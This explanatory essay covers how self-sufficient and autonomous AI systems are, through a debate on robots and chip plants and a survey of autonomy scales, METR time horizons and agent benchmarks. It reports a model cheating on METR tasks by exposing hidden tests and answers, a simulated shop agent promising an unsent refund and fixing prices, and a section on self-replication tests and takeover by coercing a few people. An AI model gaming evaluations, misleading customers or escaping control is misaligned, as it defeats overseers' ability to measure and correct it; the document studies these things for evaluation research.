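Some recent evidence supports Cotra. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of human ones. OpenAI did not design GPT-6 Astra to act in the physical world, yet the model can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. But doing that once is much easier than doing a factory job hundreds of times a day for years. The article also describes what Nvidia's Jim Fan calls the "blind gymnast" problem: robots that have practised mainly in simulations can perform spectacular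 routines but fall over when they encounter an unexpected kerb.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen humanoids that load parts at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn to hold the parts steadily. They now succeed more than 98% of the time but take 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. One reason for slow progress is a shortage of data. Training a general-purpose robot model typically takes tens of millions of hours of recorded physical interaction, and only about 500,000 usable hours exist. The shortage supports Cotra's view that the brains are a large part of the problem and Lee's view that the problem will take time to solve, although robots collect more data as they work.

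### Touch, wear and repair

Lee's main doubt about robot hands concerns touch. Picking up an object without crushing it requires the right force, and human hands are full of sensors that help us judge it. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) gives the example of a robot separating two pieces of fabric, which will distort the cloth if it presses too hard and lose its grip if it presses too lightly. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that we lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so robots have no such data to learn from. Others reply that robots can use different sensors, just as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

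Robots still have a poor sense of touch. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, told Hindustan Times that robot hands cannot match the sensitivity of human ones, which can easily find a single grain of sand. But Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Poor touch alone therefore cannot justify a forecast as late as his.

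His argument about durability is better. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week will not pay for itself, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee compares the problem to building an artificial bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Reflex, an American robot maker, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bent once a second would reach that number after about 230 days of continuous work.

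Cotra asked whether, once everybody agreed that robot bodies were good enough, we could extrapolate their production as we do for solar panels. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but thought nobody could predict when robots would become reliable enough. He said Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining cases would take.

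The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster than the amount of useful work we can show that they do. Companies shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. The average cost of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. If makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have built about 100 million by the end of 2036, the lower of the two figures Lee mentions for robots that could replace people. However, Hindustan Times reports that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research.

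Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, expects that within two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. Such a robot would still need a store of finished parts, as von Neumann's constructor did.

Cotra adds that AI systems might not need humanoids, because very intelligent systems could direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could require a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop. Nobody has a trend to extrapolate for such machines yet, so this possibility mostly widens the range of reasonable dates for the milestone.

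### What chip workers know

Lee asks us to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from malfunctioning, and much of this is *tacit knowledge* that nobody has written down.

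Cotra replied that companies will train AI systems to do this work because automating it is profitable, so the systems will acquire the knowledge before anybody needs to ask whether they can survive alone. She added that a system that is good at learning could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee questioned how profitable this would be, since replacing workers saves only their wages unless a shortage of workers limits production. Cotra answered that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for many AI developers, is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee agreed that building more plants would be profitable, but he suspected that it might be difficult precisely because the expertise is hard to transfer.

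His thought experiment is strongest against AI systems that had never worked in a chip plant. If they had run the machines for years, they would know many of the settings. Whether AI systems have the tacit knowledge therefore depends partly on where they have been deployed, and we can look at how far automation has gone.

The most advanced chip plants are already highly automated. Tom's Hardware reports in *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* that people are barely present in the leading manufacturers' cleanrooms. The trade association SEMI describes full automation as normal in wafer-processing plants but only just beginning in the later stages of assembly, testing and packaging. Tom's Hardware also reports, in *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*, that even modern plants still need people to unpack products and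 move materials between floors, and that workers in older plants push wafers around on carts.

Maintenance is much less automated. Workers replace, clean and inspect parts of the machines to prevent breakdowns, and SEMI reports that more than 97% of the logistics for these components are not designed for robots. An article on the same research in the Korean newspaper 아시아경제, *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야"*, adds that procedures differ between companies and that workers record much of the maintenance by hand. In a survey, 79 employees of chip companies and their suppliers expected automating maintenance to take 8.2 years on average. This is close to Cotra's ten years, but the estimate covers only one job in a chain that also includes mines, power stations and robot factories.

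Chip makers are now trying to have robots do more of the work in their plants. In September 2026 Samsung set up a permanent team to develop robots for its chip plants, reportedly with maintenance as the likely first target. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* describes the work as early-stage. The American chip maker GlobalFoundries uses four-legged robots for inspections. Two of them in Singapore have completed more than 90,000 inspections since April, with a 99% mission success rate, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026). The company will begin testing a humanoid robot in early 2027.

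Some people in the industry doubt that plants will ever run without humans. One argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training* that somebody will always have to build and program the robots. That has been true of all automation so far, but the argument holds only if machines never learn to do this work themselves, and Cotra and Lee disagree about whether they will.

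### The last 1%

Lee thinks factories will automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid, and it works very well if somebody puts a box of parts beside it. The leftover tasks are also scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables.

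Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks. She thinks the automation of physical work will follow a similar pattern to that of mental work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods, but later a single kind of model learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time because its training was so broad.

So far, the factory evidence fits Lee's description better. Over eleven months, a humanoid robot called Figure 02 loaded about 90,000 metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that it did the same operation throughout, while the people around it switched between tasks and dealt with the exceptions. At the Chinese bearing plant, a 2% failure rate over 60,000 parts would mean 1,200 failures, and a person must deal with any that the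 robots cannot fix. These are early machines, though, and their present limits do not show how quickly they will improve.

An almost fully automated economy would still depend on people for the few tasks it couldn't do itself. If people supplied 1% of the labour in every mine, plant and power station, the economy could be 100 times as productive per human worker and still stop soon after they died.

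### Counting the people

Because full self-sufficiency may come very late, Cotra also proposes a weaker measure, the number of people an AI population needs to keep going. She guesses that today it needs tens of millions. Nobody has counted, and she would like researchers to map every stage of AI production and record what people and machines do at each one.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people AI systems could depend on before they need none. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of people, who could be unskilled if they wore cameras and earpieces so that AI systems could tell them what to do. Lee thinks the scattered tasks would require far more people, though he isn't sure whether that means millions or hundreds of millions.

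To see what their forecasts might imply, suppose AI systems need 30 million people today, and count how many times that number must halve to reach 1,000:

log₂(30,000,000 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 15

Fifteen halvings in 10 years means one every 8 months. Over 50 years, it means one every 40 months.

| Time from now | People needed if the number halves every 8 months | People needed if it halves every 40 months |
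|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.8 million | 20 million |
| 5 years | 170,000 | 11 million |
| 10 years | 900 | 3.8 million |
| 50 years | – | 900 |

The two paths are far apart after two years, so we could learn a lot from even a rough count repeated every year or so. But steady halving is only an assumption. Lee's argument about the last 1% implies that the number might fall quickly at first and then stall.

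The count must also distinguish the people AI systems need from the people the industry employs. Data-centre construction adds thousands of jobs, but if all the builders died, existing data centres would keep running for a while. The AI population is also growing, which can raise the total even as each copy of a model becomes less dependent on people. If the number of people needed per copy halved while the number of copies tripled, the total would rise by 50%. Cotra asks about an AI population of millions, and using the same population size for every count would avoid this problem.

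### Copying without upkeep

A model might also copy itself onto computers that people maintain, by renting them or taking them over. It would have to obtain its own parameters, get computing power, install itself on the computers and keep its access to them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for simplified versions of these steps, such as passing an identity check at a bank or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the institute's 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

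The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and staying in place. UK AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed at replicating in the real world, and it had no evidence that models were trying to do so spontaneously. Replication requires a model to complete every step in sequence, which is harder than completing any one of them. A model with an independent 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The institute therefore treats failure on the component tasks as evidence that a model cannot replicate, but does not treat success on all of them as proof that it can. The results cover models up to October 2025, so newer ones may do better.

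A model that could spread across the internet might escape the control of the company that made it, but it would be no closer to self-sufficiency, because every copy would still run in a data centre where people repair the equipment.

### Dependence, danger and intelligence

AI systems that need people to run the power stations would destroy themselves by killing everyone, which is why Cotra links self-sufficiency to the risk of human extinction. Yamakawa adds that people could use this dependence to bargain with AI systems and might deliberately delay self-sufficiency to keep that advantage, but he warns that doing so could entrench a conflict between humans and AI.

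AI systems' dependence on people offers less protection against a takeover than it seems to. It deters only a system that acts to keep itself running and can identify what that requires. It also doesn't rule out a takeover in which people survive, since AI systems could persuade or force some of them to do the physical work. Cotra worries most about the point at which AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, because a small group of coerced or willing helpers would then be enough for a takeover.

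Physical dependence also doesn't limit how intelligent a system can be. Lee himself accepts that an AI model could in theory make all of a society's high-level decisions, and direct people through earpieces to carry them out, a decade or more before robots could do everything those people do. Such a model would be extremely capable, but it would shut down if people stopped following its instructions and let the power fail.

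Surviving without people would be much stronger evidence that AI systems are capable than depending on people is that they are not. A population of AI systems that kept its own mines, chip plants and power stations running would have to be very capable, because a weak one would fail at the first serious breakdown. Dependence would start to be evidence of limited capability if companies gave capable models good robots and ten years of practice, and the models still could not keep a chip plant running.

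### What would settle the dispute

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Cotra would make her forecast for robots later if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next few years. She would also like to know whether engineers could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is cost, which tends to fall with experience, or a lack of knowledge. Lee would make his forecast earlier if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even with mediocre hands.

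If chip plants filled up with specialised robots, such as wheeled carts and fixed arms, while humanoids remained rare, Cotra would see automation advancing through the supply chain, but Lee would see a sign that people would keep an essential role. The number of people still needed would help decide between these interpretations, especially if it stopped falling.

A company could also test this directly by keeping everyone out of a highly automated chip plant for a month, letting people in only when the machines could not continue, and recording the reason for each visit. Visits to replace worn-out robots would support Lee's worry about durability, and visits to adjust undocumented settings would support his worry about tacit knowledge. If the visits became rare, and similar trials in mines and power stations gave the same result, his median of 50 years would be hard to defend.

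## How autonomy is scored and tested

Researchers have two main ways to measure how far an AI system works without people. They rate it on a scale, usually based on what its user has to do, or they give it tasks to do without help and count how many it completes. The rating mostly reflects what people have decided to let the system do, while the test mostly measures what it can do under conditions people have arranged.

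### Scales for dividing the work

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of undersea robots whose operators stay at the surface. Signals travel slowly through water, so it helps if the robot's computer can make some decisions itself. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. The levels describe how decisions are divided, so a designer could assign level 10 to a computer that makes bad decisions.

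Since 2014, the engineering body SAE International has published levels of driving automation numbered from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no driver within stated limits, such as certain streets in good weather, and a level 5 car has no such limits. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the car to do, so a level 4 taxi remains level 4 even if it often crashes.

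*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects several scales that apply the same idea to AI agents. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's scale adapts the driving levels. A level 1 agent can do a single automated task, a level 3 agent does most tasks but relies on a person for critical decisions, and a level 5 agent does everything without oversight. These definitions combine what an agent can do with whether anybody oversees it, so an agent that could do every task but whose owner approved every step would have no clear place on the scale.

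Morris and colleagues name their levels after the AI's role, which rises from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Feng and colleagues name theirs after the user's role:

1. An *operator* plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
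4. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for an important action.
5. An *observer* can read the log and press an off-switch.

The "consultant", who gives the advice, is therefore the AI on Morris and colleagues' scale and the user on Feng and colleagues' scale.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a simpler scale with four levels. The system can only recommend, can act if a person approves, can act unless a person stops it, or can act with no human involvement. Lassiter and Bent also describe a measure taken from records of use, the *human intervention rate*:

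intervention rate = tasks in which a person stepped in ÷ all tasks

| Scale | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Design: who chooses an action and who can stop it |
| SAE | Design: what the manufacturer intends the car to do without a driver |
| Feng and colleagues | Design: the role left to the user |
| OECD | Design: whether an action needs approval |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy levels | Use: the role people give the AI, within what its ability allows |
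| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Ability and oversight together |
| Human intervention rate | Observed use |

### One agent on three scales

Suppose the shop's owner gives her agent a second job. Every night it looks for customers who have paid twice and prepares their refunds, but it sends each refund only after she clicks "approve". In a month it prepares 200 refunds. She approves 196 unchanged and corrects the other 4.

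How autonomous the agent is depends on the scale. It is at level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because its user is an approver, but at the second-lowest of four levels on the OECD's, because it cannot act without approval. Judged by intervention rate, it is not autonomous at all. Its rate is 100%, because Lassiter and Bent count a manual approval as an intervention and the user gave or withheld approval every time.

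The owner could change this arrangement in two ways. In one, she gives up her approvals and keeps only an off-switch, which she never uses. In the other, she keeps her approvals but replaces the model with a weaker one that gets 60 of the 200 refunds wrong.

| Measure | Original arrangement | Off-switch only | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' level | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
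| OECD level | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Refunds with an intervention | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Refunds the agent got wrong | 2% | 2% | 30% |

All three autonomy scores rise when the owner stops checking the agent's work, but none changes when the agent becomes fifteen times as likely to make a mistake. Only the error rate, which is not an autonomy score, shows that the model is weaker. An intervention rate that counted only corrections, not routine approvals, would also show this, but only while the owner was still checking.

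Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue *autonomy certificates*, each giving the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it does not exceed that level, and the body would run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. If the shop's agent gained access to the customer database, for example, it might need approval in new situations. A buyer could learn from the certificate how much freedom the agent takes, but would need a separate test of whether it does the job well.

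### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known test of what models can do unaided comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

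1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber-security. Each has a clear goal, and a program can score the result.
2. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates.
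3. The model attempts each task six times, inside software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which we can write as

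*P*(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this late-2025 model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two values make *b* about 0.58, and the curve then predicts success on about 71% of one-hour tasks. Extrapolating the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 7 seconds. METR declines to report 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, but the extrapolation shows how much the horizon depends on the choice of 50%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls 50% a low bar and argues that a graph built on it does not address reliability,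 which he considers the main weakness of such models.

A 50% success rate can also combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, when it put the model's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who knew which tasks the agent always completes could leave it to do those unsupervised.

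METR says the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work by itself. It adds that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't show whether it would be wise to leave the agent unattended for two hours.

### From thirty seconds to a working week

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in late 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

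The interval is wide because the method needs tasks that the model fails. If a model solves almost every task, the data cannot show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The 3-hour estimate for GPT-5 is therefore much more reliable than the estimates for later models on the same tasks.

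METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 and published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. The models did much worse at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

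### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

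| How METR scores a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure suits a customer, who doesn't want a program that only appears to work. But it may understate the model's capability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for an ability the task was not meant to test. Excluding the runs with cheating removes most of the evidence about long tasks. The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, though a model that is good at finding loopholes may find others.

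The episode also shows that people still need to check the results when a model is tested unaided. Programs flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers read them and decide the scores. An owner who leaves such a model working overnight has no reviewers, so her "completed" jobs may include some that METR would have marked as failures.

### What these tests leave out

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace human workers, partly because of differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones. A program must be able to score every answer, which reduces the need for judgment. No task involves other agents, and few require economical use of a limited resource or impose a severe penalty for a mistake. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, goals change during a project, and colleagues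 may disagree about whether the result is good.

An agent can pass automatic tests and still leave a lot of work for a person. In a 2025 follow-up, METR gave agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source software projects. The agents' code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the submissions METR examined was ready to use without changes. They lacked documentation, tests of their own or the formatting that the projects required. Models have improved a great deal since then, but any benchmark scored by automatic tests can still count unfinished work as a success.

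In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses company data to estimate newer models' 80% horizons on real internal tasks. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible assignments. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

Part of this difference comes from which people the researchers time. METR's professionals start each task with little background, like a new employee, and someone who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. If that accounts for a factor of 10, messier work and other differences have to explain only a factor of about 3 or 4. Researchers also choose which tasks to give their agents, and if they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than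 the agents' ability.

### Tests closer to paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete. The projects include animations, architectural plans and video games, and the typical one took a person about 11 hours. Each agent receives the freelancer's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, though some agents at the time could not properly inspect the videos or three-dimensional models they produced.

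The index excludes projects that required talking with the client. This makes the test fairer to agents, which might otherwise fail because they couldn't get an answer. It also removes a large part of many freelancers' work, finding out what the client wants.

GDPx, a benchmark the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, requires agents to find more of the information themselves. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a task in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent must search roughly 2,000 files for the relevant facts and has up to eight hours. The best model scored 12% across eleven fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. SemiAnalysis contrasts GDPx with OpenAI's older GDPval test, where the prompt supplies every detail the model needs, which means a person has already done the search.

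In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of general capability, but none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

These results suggest that current models need people for more than permission. The agents had the files and were free to act, yet they usually did not produce acceptable work. But a pass-or-fail score does not show whether a person would need five minutes or five hours to finish a failed eight-hour project.

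### Models that run a shop

Running a business requires a model to choose its own next task, deal with people and handle the consequences of its earlier decisions. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this trial, called Project Vend, the model chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves. They also acted as the model's wholesaler, but the model was not told this.

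The shop began with $1,000 and lost more than $200. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. People did the physical work and the model was free to set its prices, so none of these mistakes came from its lack of a body or of permission.

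In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran shops in several cities and mostly stopped losing money. The models had improved, but staff had also given them a customer database and a stock list showing what each item had cost, and required them to check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. Staff also added a second AI agent as a manager. Anthropic thought the required checks had helped a lot, but that the manager had not helped much. Customers could still talk the models into bad deals. At the Wall Street Journal's office, reporters persuaded a version of the shopkeeper to give away nearly everything, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

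Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model manages a vending machine for a year, starting with $500. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Simulated suppliers can haggle and cheat, but the machine needs no human to restock it, and no reporters try to talk the model into giving them free drinks. Andon Labs reported that the model had promised a refund it never sent and coordinated prices with competitors. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so the profit partly reflects conduct that a real owner could not allow.

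### Help built into the set-up

A model that works alone during a test may still have had a lot of help beforehand. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) attribute every result to a configured system of four parts: the model, the *harness*, the environment, and the person or institution that delegates the work. The harness is the software around the model, including its instructions, tools, memory and rules for retrying. People usually write the harness, so a score for the whole system partly measures their work.

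Changing the harness can greatly change an agent's score. ShellBench tests agents on personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes.

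METR's staff choose a harness for each model after watching it attempt a separate set of practice tasks, and they adjust the harness to remove failures they think are unrelated to ability. For example, METR slightly modified its usual harness for two OpenAI models, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The staff also repair broken tasks, restart interrupted runs and check that the model had a large enough text budget. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

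Repairing a broken test does not do any work that the model should have done itself. Choosing the model's tools does help it, but people choose them once and the model then uses them on every task. Help should lower our estimate of the model when somebody must work it out afresh for each task, as with a hint about where the fault lies. By this standard, Project Vend's stock list is ordinary equipment. The rule that the model must check a price before quoting it is closer to a correction, because staff added it after the model had not learned to check for itself.

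Retries can hide help too. Suppose a model faces nine tasks, and, like GPT-5, it always succeeds on three, always fails on three and succeeds half the time on the other three. With one attempt at each, it completes 4.5 tasks on average, or 50%. If it has five attempts and only the best counts, the average rises to

3 + 3 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 5.9 tasks

or 66%. If it must succeed all five times, the average falls to 3 + 3 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1 tasks, or 34%. All three figures describe the same model. The 66% is a fair measure of unaided work only if the model or a program can pick out the good attempt. If a person has to choose it, the person is supplying part of the ability. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three of its identical runs.

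### Separating inability from missing permission

Feng and colleagues suggest an *assisted evaluation*, in which a user is available to help the agent. In the first round, the user does nothing. If the agent falls short of a chosen pass mark, the user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on up the scale of involvement until the agent passes. The result is the least involvement the agent needs to pass. Testers can save money by starting at the level they expect the agent to need and moving up or down from there.

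This is a better design than a single unaided run, but it needs one change to answer the question about ability. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, an approver may supply a password or sign off an action, which can be pure permission, or help a stuck agent, which may require skill. A careful approver also catches mistakes, so an agent that passes only with an approver may have needed either permission or help catching mistakes.

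A simple solution is to have a program approve every request without reading it, so that the agent gets permission but no help with judgment. Testers can then add other kinds of help one at a time and see which raise the score. The invented results below are for two agents that each attempt the same 100 refunds, using a copy of the shop's accounts and pretend money.

| Help available | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
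|---|---|---|
| None, and requests for approval go unanswered | 10 | 10 |
| A program approves every request | 85 | 15 |
| A person also supplies facts that only the owner knows | 92 | 30 |
| A person also corrects mistakes | 96 | 91 |

The agents scored the same unaided and nearly the same with full help. Automatic approval alone raised Agent A's score by 75 refunds, so Agent A had mostly lacked permission. Agent B mostly lacked ability, because its score stayed low until somebody corrected its work.

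The person who supplies facts must not accidentally give away the answer. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was reading people's tiny movements as the taps approached the right number. A helper in an AI test can give a similar cue by asking "Are you sure?" only when the agent is wrong. Testers can avoid this by choosing a helper who doesn't know the correct refund and writing down in advance which facts the helper may reveal.

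Safety filters are another kind of missing permission, and automatic approval does not remove them. SemiAnalysis found that filters had lowered some models' GDPx scores in cyber-security, biology and alignment. To measure how much the filters lower a score, testers need to run the same tasks on a version of the model without them. This usually requires the developer's cooperation, as when OpenAI gave METR both the finished GPT-5.6 Sol and what it called a "railfree" version.

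## Why people step in when AI systems are at work

Testers can find out what an agent lacks by adding one kind of help at a time, but people don't do this during ordinary work. When a shop owner takes over from her agent on a busy afternoon, she only wants to get the job done. The log will record that she stepped in, but usually not why. Without the reason, we can't tell whether her intervention is evidence about the agent's ability.

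She might have stepped in for any of four reasons:

| Reason | Example from the shop | Would a more capable agent have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent taxes a delivery wrongly and the owner corrects it | Yes |
| Missing permission | The agent needs a password that only the owner has | No |
| Refusal by someone else | A courier's help desk hangs up on automated callers | Usually not |
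| Preference or law | The owner likes to answer complaints herself | No |

A person stepping in is direct evidence of an AI system's weakness only when the system can't do the work itself. Other reasons for stepping in can be indirect evidence, for instance if an owner keeps a password to herself because the agent once misused it, but often they are no evidence at all. For example, European Union law generally gives people a right to human review when software alone refuses them a loan. That right applies however good the software is, so the reviewer's involvement is equally likely whether the software is good or bad (a likelihood ratio of 1).

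We can tell the reasons apart by asking whether the result would have been right if the person had not used her own judgment. We can find this out in a test by using automatic approval.

### Anthropic's records of its own agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but in the API data they could study only separate *tool calls*, such as running a command or sending a message. They sampled 998,481 of these calls. They couldn't read the underlying conversations because of privacy rules, so they had Claude classify the calls and checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

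A *turn* in Claude Code starts when Claude begins on a request and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This makes it less likely that interventions fell because staff had stopped checking, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

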